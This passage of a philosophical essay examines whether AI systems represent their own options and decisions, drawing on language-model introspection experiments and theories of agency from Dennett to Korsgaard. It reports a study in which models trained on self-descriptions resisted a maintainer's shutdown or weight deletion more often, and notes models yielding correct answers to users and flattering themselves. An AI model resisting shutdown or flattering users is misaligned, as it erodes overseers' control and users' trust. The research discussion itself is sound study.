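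Binder and colleagues found such an advantage when models predicted their own behavior. But Singh and colleagues point out that the models needed special training and could have succeeded by simulating what they would do, a possibility Binder's group also noted. A calculator can similarly "predict" its answer to a sum by working it out, without any description of how it calculates.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested models' judgements about language in 2025 and got a negative result. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Song's team found that similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report. Two models with similar training tend to behave alike, so each can predict the other well without access to its internal states. In a related paper, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues argue that a causal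 link between a state and a report is not enough for introspection. For example, a model might infer from a strange sentence it has written that its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, must be high. Another model could infer the same thing from the same sentence.

Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* used Binder's test and found no privileged access in two models with 8 billion parameters. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. Part of this advantage may come from private reasoning that some models write before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which write none, also had the advantage.

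Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader test that included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured 12 models and model settings on nine evaluations, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They then compared ways of predicting which situations would produce more of the behaviour:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
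|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the same questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general, and mainly made the answers more flattering. The newest and largest models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before the training.

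These findings are strong evidence against taking a model's general statements about itself at face value, but weaker evidence against the self-model thesis. A model could be bad at predicting how often it will give in to users next week and still represent two options and its choice between them now. Even excellent self-prediction would not show that a model represents itself as choosing.

### Using self-estimates to decide

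Most of these experiments test whether a decision process shapes a report, but the sensitivity condition requires influence in the opposite direction. The clearest candidates for testing that influence are experiments in which a model can decline a task it predicts it will fail.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. With these stakes, a model should accept a contract if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%, or above some higher threshold if it is averse to risk. Given their own estimates of success, the models chose roughly as they would if they were maximising expected utility, with many of the larger models averse to risk.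 But they made poor decisions because their estimates were too high. Overconfidence can be much larger on harder tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%.

This looks like the game program that takes the hard line if its estimate q is high enough. However, Barkan and colleagues did not alter the estimates, so a model might accept a contract and state a high estimate for the same reason, that the task looks easy. Attitudes to risk also affect the choice. After some failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts although its estimates fell only a little, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as high risk aversion.

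Ackerman tested self-knowledge through models' choices rather than their stated estimates. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the team's score. Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong in an earlier test. This held after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, but the correlations never exceeded about 0.3. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. The model is meant to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Some recent models had modest success. This is a case of self-prediction affecting a choice, although a network could also succeed by lowering the score of whichever answer ranked highest, without representing that answer as its own.

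Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, intervened on Gemma 3's activations. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain, then made a vector from the difference between its activations on questions where it was confident and questions where it was not. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention. This rose to 66.5% when they added the "low confidence" version of the vector at full strength, and fell to 7.0% with the "high confidence" version.

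The effect is large, but the vector may have changed more than a self-estimate. Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence by the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of abstaining, so adding the vector could push the model directly towards answering, regardless of how it represents its own accuracy. In the game program's terms, they may have changed the outcome of the comparison and not the stored number q. In a further analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. But "confidence in abstaining" is the model's probability of abstaining, which is nearly the behaviour they wanted to explain.

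The researchers also asked four models to rate their own earlier answers. These ratings helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the answer probabilities. The ratings are a better candidate for a self-model because they assess the model's own output. But the researchers did not alter the ratings, so this evidence is only correlational.

### Changing what a model represents about itself

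Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, changed models' descriptions of themselves by training copies of five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, the running program or its goal. The statements contained no preferences or intentions. They then gave the models scenarios in which a maintainer wanted to end one of these things. Models that identified with their weights rejected deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models that identified with the running program rejected ending it 52 points more often.

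The models' decisions depended on the specific content of their self-description. When a proposal would shut down the current system and delete its copy of the weights, models that identified with their weights approved it 74% of the time if an identical system would take over, but only 18% of the time if the replacement was unrelated. The original models approved it 47% and 58% of the time, respectively. A general rise in self-protection would not raise approval in the first case while lowering it in the second.

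This is good evidence that a self-representation can shape choices. Training alters many things in a network at once, but *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that other beliefs about oneself affected behaviour in most of the tested cases even when researchers supplied them in the prompt, without training. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models' choices also shifted after they read their own self-descriptions, slightly more than after they read unrelated prose. The choices moved away from the models' usual behaviour, which an accurate self-description should have left unchanged. All of this evidence concerns a model's beliefs about what it is or what it is like, not how it represents its present options and decision.

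Options are easier to find in an agent's written reasoning, where it may list several moves before making one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simple grid worlds and found that they often represented their situation and the value of each move more reliably than they acted on this information. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its action tended to follow the new text. Editing the agent's activations had much less effect. The written reasoning therefore influences the action, but it also contains facts about the grid, so replacing it changes the agent's world model as well as any self-model.

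The experiments bear on the thesis in different ways:

| Experiment | Options | Decision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injection | Not tested | Not tested, except that models judge afterwards whether an output was intended | Not tested |
| Choosing for fictitious characters | The prompt supplies two | Reports reflect how the model weighs attributes | Not tested for the report |
| Predicting one's own behaviour | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
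| Contracts and the Delegate Game | The prompt supplies two | Not tested directly | Correlations only |
| Altering confidence | The prompt supplies five | Not tested directly | Large effect, but perhaps not through a self-estimate |
| Training on what "I" refers to | The prompt supplies them | Not tested | Supported for a different kind of self-model |
| Replacing written reasoning | Agents represent the values of moves | Not tested separately | Supported for the reasoning as a whole |

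### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only a model's representation of its own ability or decision and then checks that its choices change as the new content would predict. Researchers could do this with bets. A model would first submit an answer, so that it could no longer affect the result, and then choose whether to accept each of two bets:

- A bet on success wins $1 if the answer is right and loses $3 if it is wrong.
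- A bet on failure wins $3 if the answer is wrong and loses $1 if it is right.

Both bets break even when the model's probability of being right is 0.75, but they favour opposite estimates:

| Estimate of being right | Bet on success | Bet on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Expected loss of $0.60, so decline | Expected gain of $0.60, so accept |
| 0.8 | Expected gain of $0.20, so accept | Expected loss of $0.20, so decline |

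The researchers would build a vector for high self-estimates from text in which the model assesses its own work and has nothing to accept or decline. They would then inject it after the model had submitted its answer. If the vector raised the model's estimate from 0.6 to 0.8, the model should reverse its choices on both bets. If the vector only made the model more willing to accept things, the model would accept both. The researchers would also have to check that the injection didn't change the model's estimates of other models' answers. If it did, the vector might only have made the questions seem easier.

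Even a clear success would only concern the model's estimate of its ability, so the researchers would need a second vector to test the decision condition. They could make it by comparing prompts in which the model's choice is final with prompts in which a human operator will choose, then inject it into a task that does not specify who decides. A model that uses this representation should commit to one plan when the vector indicates that the choice is its own, and prepare for both when it indicates that the operator will choose. If the injection changed nothing, the result would be hard to interpret, because the vector might have missed the representation or the model might not have one.

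## Whether agency lies in the system or in the observer's description

Suppose researchers inject a vector for "the operator will choose" into a language model, and the model starts preparing for two plans instead of one. The vector affects the model, but the researchers named it and chose the prompts that produced it. Someone who thinks agency exists only in an observer's description could accept the result and still say the talk of choosing comes from the researchers.

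### The frame-dependence argument

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the most direct case for this view. They start from Barandiaran's definition of an agent and divide it into four requirements: a boundary, actions that start within the system, a goal, and outputs that adapt to inputs in pursuit of the goal. They argue that each requirement depends on a choice that the system itself does not settle:

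1. An observer has to draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers.
2. An observer has to choose the variables that show where an action starts. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not seem to be the source of its own fall, whereas a bird does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. Making this exact requires a causal model, and the answer depends on what the model includes.
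3. An observer has to decide which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° behaves as if it wanted 20°, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to convince everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.
4. An observer has to decide which changes count as adaptation. A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs seems to adapt, but it is also a fixed rule, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

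Abel and colleagues call these four choices together a *reference frame*. Since agency requires all four properties, they conclude that nobody can measure a system's agency without choosing a frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

They support the second premise with cases in which one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not. The mouse on the ice can illustrate this. If the graph includes the mouse's move, its position and the cheese, the procedure for discovering agents labels the move a decision. If a researcher records only the moves, the graph contains nothing that a move could affect, so the procedure finds no agent. Kenton and colleagues add that if a graph leaves out a decision, the procedure will instead label the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions. If a researcher left out only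 the move, the procedure would therefore label the mouse's position a decision.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the graph is. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will bring. A detailed graph shows two agents, because the actor's goal is a high predicted reward and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction. A simpler graph of the same program shows one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate.

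These graphs do not contradict each other. The graph with only the moves leaves out the information needed to find an agent, and the choice of graph does not affect whether the mouse would go left if the cheese were there. Speed is also relative to a frame, but a train's speed relative to the track is not a matter of choice. The premises also have limits. For example, Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, but only that in some cases the choice of variables makes an agent appear or disappear. Some systems could therefore get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. The argument shows that a claim about agency should state its frame, but it does not show that a suitable frame can turn anything into an agent.

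Kagan and colleagues hope to avoid frames by requiring that a system's rules change with its own past activity, but whether a system meets this requirement still depends on what the observer counts as the rule and what as memory. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a stored number, and adds 1 to that number whenever the result is above 10. If the number starts at 2, an input of 6 gives 12, and the next input of 6 gives 18. An observer could correctly say either that the rule has changed from doubling to tripling, or that the program has followed one fixed rule all along, which includes updating the stored number.

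### The pebble that chooses to obey physics

A critic of Salamon's "could/would/should" agents took the observer's freedom much further:

1. By studying a pebble closely enough, someone could learn the laws of physics.
2. They could then use those laws to calculate what would happen in all sorts of alternative situations.
3. They could list everything the pebble "could" do, including floating upwards, and give a value of zero to everything except obeying physics.
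4. The pebble always takes the option with the highest value, so it is a could/would/should agent.

If a pebble can be described as having options and values, so can anything, and Salamon's definition excludes nothing. The obvious reply is that the pebble's options and values exist only in the observer's description. A chess program stores moves and scores in its memory, where an engineer can find and change them, but a pebble has no stored option, such as "float upwards", that someone could delete to see how its behaviour changes.

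The critic can then ask who decides what counts as a representation. With a long enough codebook, an observer could match a pebble's many atoms and tiny cracks to a list of options, so that a longer crack on one side means a higher score for rolling left. The options would then, in a sense, be inside the pebble.

One answer is that the rest of the system must use a representation in a way that fits its meaning. If an engineer raises a chess program's score for a move, the program becomes more likely to play that move. But if an observer reads the length of a crack in a pebble as a score for rolling left, lengthening the crack does not make the pebble more likely to roll left, unless the damage happens to unbalance it.

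When a catalyst lets a chemical settle into a state of lower energy, an observer could still call that energy a "score" that affects the outcome. But the chemical's energy really is lower in that state, whereas a chess program can give its highest score to a losing move. The possibility of error is a good sign that something is a representation. This test depends partly on the observer, though, because a high score for a losing move is a mistake only if the score is about winning.

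### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses what the thing was built or evolved to do, and the *intentional stance* treats it as having beliefs and desires. From the intentional stance, a thermostat turns on the heat because it "believes" the room is too cold.

Dennett defined agents by how well this stance predicts them. He thought that observers could choose whether to take the stance, but could not decide whether it would work. *Real Patterns*, his 1991 paper, argues that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. Assuming that a chess program wants to win lets an observer predict many of its moves with little effort, whereas assuming that a pebble wants to obey physics adds nothing to the predictions of physics.

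A later definition by Laurent Orseau and others makes this more exact by counting a system as an agent if attributing a goal to it makes its behaviour easier to compress. Kenton and colleagues object that if a system only ever makes one choice between two moves, the description of its behaviour is already about as short as it can be, so a goal cannot shorten it. They add that compression depends only on what a system actually does, so even their rock in the pipe could pass as an agent that wants to stop the water.

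The more important limit for the self-model thesis is that the stance works equally well for two systems that behave alike, such as the two tic-tac-toe programs. The difference between the programs is also a real pattern, but an observer has to look inside them to find it.

### As-if agency

Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and others have formalised Dennett's idea mathematically. They ask what it takes to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether true agency requires anything more.

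Part of this work considers only behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of a goal and a believed environment makes that behaviour the only perfect strategy. For example, if a program always outputs left, left, right, an observer can say that it wants to succeed and believes any other sequence would destroy its only chance of success. An observer can describe a thermostat or a pebble in the same way.

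McGregor and colleagues call this a "no-go theorem" in a sense, because it means nobody can pick out agents just by checking whether their behaviour is ideal for some goal. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents in this way even in principle. They doubt that explanations like the one for left, left, right are ever useful, but their framework cannot yet rank one explanation above another. They suspect the answer will involve limits on memory and computing power.

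Other work in the programme uses an *interpretation map*, which assigns a belief to each of a system's internal states. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor introduced it in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), where the beliefs are probabilities. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version in which a belief is a set of possibilities.

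For example, suppose a coin is under one of two cups. A robot can look under them or swap them, and its memory has three states. It starts in state C. It enters state A if the coin appears on the left and state B if the coin appears on the right. When it swaps the cups, it also switches between A and B. Here are three ways to interpret its memory:

| State | Ordinary reading | Reversed reading | Empty reading |
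|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coin on the left | Coin on the right | Either side |
| B | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | Either side |
| C | Either side | Either side | Either side |

A map is consistent if, after every action and observation, the new belief includes every possibility that the old belief and the new information leave open. The ordinary reading is consistent, and so is the reversed reading if the observer adds that the robot believes its camera swaps left and right. The empty reading is also consistent because the definition allows a system to forget. But a map on which both A and B mean "left" would be inconsistent if the robot's camera is assumed to work normally, because the robot enters B when it sees the coin on the right.

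Whether a reading is consistent is therefore a fact about the robot, but several readings may be consistent, and the robot's dynamics do not determine which is correct. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the choice between them "belongs to the observer". They also think an observer has to choose the system's boundary, what it is trying to do and how.

Virgo and colleagues' main theorem is that any system that keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits can be consistently interpreted as having a model of those surroundings. This includes even a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its single "belief" is always that the door is somewhere it will stay open. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. The sensitivity condition excludes the doorstop too, because it has no second state for an experimenter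 to put it in.

### Explanations and causes

List treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency. In a 2024 draft, List asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view an AI system as an agent with alternatives and control over its actions. In the later version, List asks only for "good explanatory reasons" to do so.

List uses this test to exclude chess computers and thermostats, because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. We could describe a chess computer as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next one. But List concedes in a footnote that if stating the rule requires the program's scoring function, the description may still involve choice. This concession is serious because chess has far too many positions to write out, so the only practical way to state the rule is usually to say that the program plays the move its search scores highest.

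List adds that an AI system could qualify if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. This seems to make the verdict depend on the people doing the explaining. With better tools for reading neural networks, researchers might find a simple explanation that doesn't mention choice, even though the network had not changed. List can answer that the tools would change only the evidence. His condition of causal control is more helpful here, because it requires that the action would change if the system's intention did. Once researchers have identified which internal state is the intention, whether the system meets this condition is a fact about the system.

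Stafiniak and Claude agree with Dennett that an agent is a real pattern, but make the stronger claim that the algorithmic pattern "is the agent causation". They think that when a system's representation of its own decision affects what it does, the agent has caused the action, and no extra power is needed. They compare this to the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules. People first identified heat by how it feels, and they identify free will by how deciding feels, but in both cases what they identified may not depend on the feeling.

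This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks an agent needs some power beyond its mechanism, but it does not answer the as-if programme, because Stafiniak and Claude require a part of the system to represent its own decision. If whether a part does this depends on how an observer interprets the system, then so does the claim that the agent caused the action.

### Definitions based on a system's own dynamics

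Two recent proposals try to define agency without relying on an observer's interpretation. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) count a system as an agent only if it condenses its fine details into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain those details. In a bacterium, for example, chemical reactions combine many signals into the level of one protein, which controls how the bacterium swims. A steam engine's mechanical governor doesn't meet this requirement because it responds directly to speed without condensing anything.

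Language models meet both requirements, but Horibe and Suzuki still deny that they are agents, because designers set the objective that shaped them. A bacterium's constraints, by contrast, come from its self-maintenance. Whether a language model counts as an agent therefore depends partly on its history, and two identical systems could be classified differently if only one had a designer. A system's present dynamics are not enough to settle whether it is an agent, but this does not make agency relative to the observer.

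Horibe and Suzuki also bring in an observer, because they require a gap between a system's own dynamics and an observer's model of the system. They insist that this gap concerns how the system is organised and would remain even if the observer's predictions were perfect. Yet their evidence that a bacterium has such a gap is that no fixed model captures how it reorganises itself, and they acknowledge that their measures are external evaluations.

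Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, criticise Dennett's approach for predicting behaviour without explaining what starts an action. At the lower level of their model, feedback adjusts physical quantities to reduce an error. At the higher level, a separate rule changes the equation that defines the error. For instance, the equation might require two neural networks, X and Y, to give the same result whichever runs first. The system then adjusts their connections until XY = YX. If the higher rule replaces the equation, the system starts to change again. Ohmura and colleagues identify the higher rule with the "I" that starts an action.

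This mechanism is clear, and an engineer could build it. But the higher rule is independent only because Ohmura and colleagues do not count the stored equation as part of the lower level. In a real computer, the equation would be in physical memory, and an observer who included that memory in the lower level could describe the whole machine with one set of rules. The model also does not require the system to represent alternatives, so a machine could have an "I" in this sense and still fail the options condition.

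### A swarm of honeybees

When a honeybee colony splits, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and gather in a cluster. The biologist Thomas Seeley has studied how these swarms choose a new home. Several hundred scouts search for cavities. A scout that finds one returns and dances on the cluster, and its movements indicate the site's direction and distance. Scouts dance more for better sites, so more bees visit those sites and dance for them in turn. Once enough scouts are at one site at the same time, they return and make a piping sound. The other bees warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm takes off.

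The accounts give different answers about whether the swarm is an agent:

| Account | Is the swarm an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | Only relative to a frame | An observer could draw the boundary around one bee or the whole swarm |
| Dennett | Yes | Assuming that the swarm wants a good home predicts its choice well |
| Virgo and colleagues | An observer can treat it as one | Many readings of its internal states may be consistent |
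| List | Unclear | The rules that individual scouts follow may explain the choice just as well |
| Horibe and Suzuki | Probably | The number of scouts at a site condenses many visits and then directs the swarm |
| Ohmura and colleagues | Probably not | No separate rule seems to change what the swarm is trying to achieve |
| Stafiniak and Claude | Closer to one than a single bee is | The swarm's information about itself feeds back into its decisions |

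For the self-model thesis, the narrower question is whether the swarm represents its options and its own decision. There is a good case that it represents its options. Several scouts may dance for different sites at the same time, and other bees use the dances to find those sites. A dance would guide bees to a site even if no biologist had decoded it. No single bee has to compare all the sites, because the swarm compares them through the amount of dancing for each one.

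The evidence that the swarm represents its own decision is much weaker. The piping is the best candidate, but translating it as "warm up your muscles" explains the bees' response as well as translating it as "we have decided". The piping also starts after enough scouts have gathered at the winning site, so under either translation it comes too late to affect which site wins. The number of scouts at the site does help settle the choice, but nothing in the swarm seems to represent that number as settling it, so on this evidence only observers represent the swarm's decision.

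Suppose a beekeeper sometimes moved swarms into a hive before they could choose a site. If bees had a signal that meant the choice was no longer theirs, and scouts stopped comparing sites in response, there would be a stronger case that the swarm represents its own decision.

### Where the observer's choice remains

Agency remains relative to an observer even when a system has a self-model. A program that describes itself as choosing does not need anyone else to describe it that way, but someone still has to establish that it contains such a description. The robot with the cups shows why this is difficult, because its memory has at least three consistent readings. The observer's choice therefore moves from whether the whole system is an agent to what one part of it represents.

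Evidence can still narrow the choice between reading an entry in a program's memory as a description and reading it as a command. For example, a game program's memory might record who will pick the next line of play. If the entry "operator" only makes the program prepare for both lines and wait, it could just as easily be a command to do that. But if the entry also changes whenever the operator takes or gives back control, and the program uses it to decide whether to explain the options and whether to count the result as evidence of its own skill, then the description "the operator will choose" explains all of this, while the other reading needs a separate command for each effect. An observer can still supply those commands, but can't use them to predict what the program will do on a new kind of task.

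An observer must also still choose where to draw the system's boundary, but this is less of a problem than Abel and colleagues suggest. Navigation software alone fails the decision condition, though the software and the driver together may meet all three conditions. Moving the boundary changes which system the observer is assessing without changing whether either system meets the conditions.

How freely an observer can choose a description depends on the system. A single stored bit with one effect will always have several equally good interpretations, but there are far fewer for a representation that many parts of a system use and whose errors lead to predictable mistakes. Researchers who inject a vector for "the operator will choose" could therefore test it on tasks unlike those that produced it. If the vector also makes the model produce questions about the operator's preferences and stop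 committing resources to one plan, it becomes harder to argue that the vector is only a command to wait with a convenient label.

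## Whether a self-model can give reasons, authority or responsibility

Critics can accept that a game program's self-model is accurate and shapes its moves, but still ask whether the program had any reason to make a move or has any reason to stand by it. Philosophers raised a similar complaint about explanations of human action long before anyone applied it to machines.

### The missing agent

On the standard theory of action, a desire and a belief cause a movement. In a 1992 paper, *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, David Velleman argued that this theory describes events inside a person but leaves out the person. *Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Speaks 2004) describes two kinds of case that support his argument. In one, an addict wants heroin, believes that a dealer has some, and goes to the dealer. The desire and the belief cause the trip, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt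 called such a person a "helpless bystander" to the forces at work. In the other, the motive is unconscious, as when someone offends a friend and only later realises that they did it out of resentment.

Frankfurt proposed that a desire is fully a person's own if they also want it to move them to act. Gary Watson replied that people can feel just as detached from this second desire, and suggested looking at their values instead. Velleman objected that people can feel detached from their values too.

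Velleman therefore looked for a motive that nobody can step back from while deciding. People who question one of their motives look for reasons to act on it or resist it, so they already want to act for reasons. They could not give up that desire without ceasing to decide. Velleman concludes that the desire to act for reasons plays the role of the agent. When it reinforces one of several competing motives, the person acts, much as a person digests food when their intestines do.

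Velleman thinks that a reason is a consideration that would make an action intelligible to the person doing it, so the desire to act for reasons is also a desire to make sense to oneself. The philosopher Dave Ward summarises Velleman's agent as a system driven to act in ways that make sense to it. Such a system needs a self-model because it has to represent what it is doing and why. The self-model thesis requires only that this representation affect the decision, while Velleman also requires a drive to act in ways that the representation can explain.

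Speaks finds two desires in this proposal. A person cannot lose the desire to act for reasons and remain an agent, but that desire doesn't determine which of two actions to take when there are reasons for both. A desire to act for the *best* reasons could determine this, but people can lose that desire and still be agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* adds that many people seem not to want to understand themselves, such as those who would rather not think about the compromises they have made. Velleman has since described the motive less as an ordinary desire and more as a drive built into how a mind works. That makes the motive easier to imagine in a machine, but harder to confirm or rule out in people.

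Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, thinks Velleman should not have tried to solve the problem this way, because a theory that mentions only states and events leaves out the human being, and adding another state will not help. She points out that someone who puts on a coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper on the way to the bus acts perfectly well without much deliberation or self-knowledge. On her account, someone raises an arm intentionally if they try to raise it, exercise their capacity to raise it by trying, and the arm rises because they tried.

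Hornsby admits that this account is circular, and does not offer it as an analysis. If she is right, Stafiniak and Claude are wrong that an algorithmic pattern *is* the agent's causing of an action. But her account starts from human beings who can already act, so it helps little in deciding whether a machine can, whereas Velleman describes something an engineer could look for.

### Acting because one expects to

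Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, explains how a self-model could help produce an action. A child knocks a glass off a table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you realise what is happening. Later an older child picks up the glass, calls "Here, catch!" and throws it. You make the same movement with the same goal, but this time you direct it. Velleman thinks the difference is that in the second case, you move because you have accepted that you will:

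1. You want to save the glass, and you believe that putting out your hand would save it.
2. You also have an inclination to be in conscious control of what you do. It holds you back from moving until you have accepted that you are going to.
3. You accept that you will put out your hand.
4. The same inclination now favours moving, because doing what you expect to do keeps you in conscious control.
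5. Your hand moves, which makes the thought in step 3 true.

A version of this for the game program shows how it works, and how it could go wrong. Suppose the board makes left worth 5 and right worth 4, and the program adds 2 to whichever move it expects to make:

| Expected move | Value of left | Value of right | Move made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 | Left |
| Right | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Right |

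Either expectation comes true, including the one that leads to the worse move. Velleman's agent is partly protected against this mistake because it wants its actions to make sense in light of its other motives. If a program represented left as better, going right would be hard for it to explain. Making sense of oneself therefore takes more than a self-fulfilling prediction. As Anscombe observed, "I'm going to be sick" does not normally express an intention, even if the thought causes the nausea.

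Velleman also uses this theory to explain where reasons come from. He compares acting to playing chess. A reason to sacrifice a pawn applies to anyone playing the game, whatever their temperament, because trying to win is part of playing. Someone who moves the pieces aimlessly has stopped playing, so the reason no longer applies to them. Velleman holds that reasons for acting likewise apply to anyone with the aim that makes someone an agent.

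On this view, a self-model could give a system reasons if the system also had that aim. The game program in the table lacks it, because its bonus rewards moves that match its expectations, whether or not they are intelligible. The reasons could be bad by ordinary standards. A cruel action can make sense to a cruel person because it is the sort of thing they do. Velleman accepts that people can act for ends they consider bad, and sees this as an advantage of his view over the old theory that every action aims at something good. But it means that a system could understand itself completely and still have little reason to behave well.

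### Knowing by observing and knowing by deciding

People usually know what they are doing without watching themselves. Anscombe made this idea central to the philosophy of action in her 1957 book *Intention*, and illustrated it with a shopper who buys what is on a list and a detective who follows and writes down each purchase. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper made a mistake in shopping and the detective made a mistake in writing the list.

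Richard Moran drew a related distinction in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). People can use evidence about themselves to predict what they will do, as they would for anyone else, or they can settle the question by deciding what to do. One of his examples, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre, is a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats the resolution only as evidence, it looks weak, because earlier resolutions failed. But the gambler can also reconsider the reasons for stopping and commit to them again, and evidence about past failures cannot replace that commitment.

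Velleman calls these two kinds of knowledge *receptive* and *directive*. When you catch the glass by reflex, your knowledge is receptive, because you find out what your hand is doing by observing it. Directive knowledge comes before the movement and helps to cause it, as when you catch the glass on purpose.

An artificial self-model can supply receptive knowledge, because a program can read a record of its past moves and forecast the next one. Most experiments on language models' self-knowledge, including Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of predictions with behaviour, test for this kind of knowledge by scoring how well a model's statements match what it does.

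To test for directive knowledge, an experimenter could change a program's entry for its next move from "left" to "right". If the program changes the entry back to "left", the entry works like the detective's list, which records what the shopper does. If the program moves right, the entry works more like the shopper's list, which guides the action. But an ordinary command would pass this test too, since any program that stores its next instruction will carry out a different one if someone changes it.

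Velleman's account suggests that the system must also treat the entry as a claim that could be false, because directive knowledge is still knowledge. Suppose a robot stores "I am going left" and one of its wheels jams. A robot that only obeyed a command would keep driving the motor. A robot with something closer to directive knowledge would try to free the wheel and, if that failed, stop telling others to expect it on the left. Engineers could build such a robot, and it would not need to be conscious to pass this test.

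Moran's distinction also bears on Singh and colleagues' point that a language model may predict its own behaviour just by simulating it. That is a good objection to the claim that the model can observe its internal states. But people often answer "What will you do?" by considering what to do, and Moran treats this as the normal way to know one's own mind. A person who answers this way has usually made a decision, whereas a model that says it will decline a request, then considers the request afresh and accepts, has only made an incorrect prediction.

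### Korsgaard on holding oneself together

Followers of Anscombe think that knowing what you are doing in this special way is enough to make the action yours. Christine Korsgaard thinks an action belongs to a person only if the person as a whole produces it, and not just one strong desire. She argues that people therefore need something like a political constitution, a set of procedures for turning many competing motives into a single decision. As *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* quotes her, we "constitute ourselves as agents" by choosing according to the principles of practical reason, especially moral principles.

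The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with an alien invasion in which many pea-sized creatures combine to impersonate Uncle Melvin. If one whispers "Off to the left!" and another "Off to the right!", Melvin will totter back and forth, and Aunt Millie will notice. To pass as one person, the creatures need a general rule for coordinating their movements, and following it makes them a single agent. Korsgaard argues that the principles people need to become single agents must be universal in form, and that they lead to Kant's moral philosophy, in which people may act only on principles that everyone could follow together.

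An accurate self-model does not supply this unity. Suppose a game program has an attacking module and a defending module that take turns, each undoing the other's work. The program might represent both modules, the available moves, and which module chooses this turn's move. This self-model would be accurate, and changing its entry for whose turn it is would change the move. Korsgaard could still deny that the program as a whole had decided anything, because on her view it would need a rule for resolving the conflict and would have to treat that rule as its own.

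The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether agents need as much unity as Korsgaard requires. A government may control most production during a war, but in peacetime it usually lets firms compete under regulations, and the results are orderly even though nobody chose them. A mind might also work well if it left most of its activity to competing parts. The other doubt is whether unity leads to morality. Candace Vogler argues that an action needs only steps that lead to its end, as chopping nuts leads to a salad, so a thoroughly immoral person can be perfectly rational. A program could likewise adopt the rule "always take the move that most harms the opponent" and be fully unified.

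### The shmagency objection

Velleman and Korsgaard share the strategy of finding out what an agent must be like and deriving standards for action from the answer. Philosophers call this *constitutivism*. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argues that it cannot work, whatever turns out to be essential to agency:

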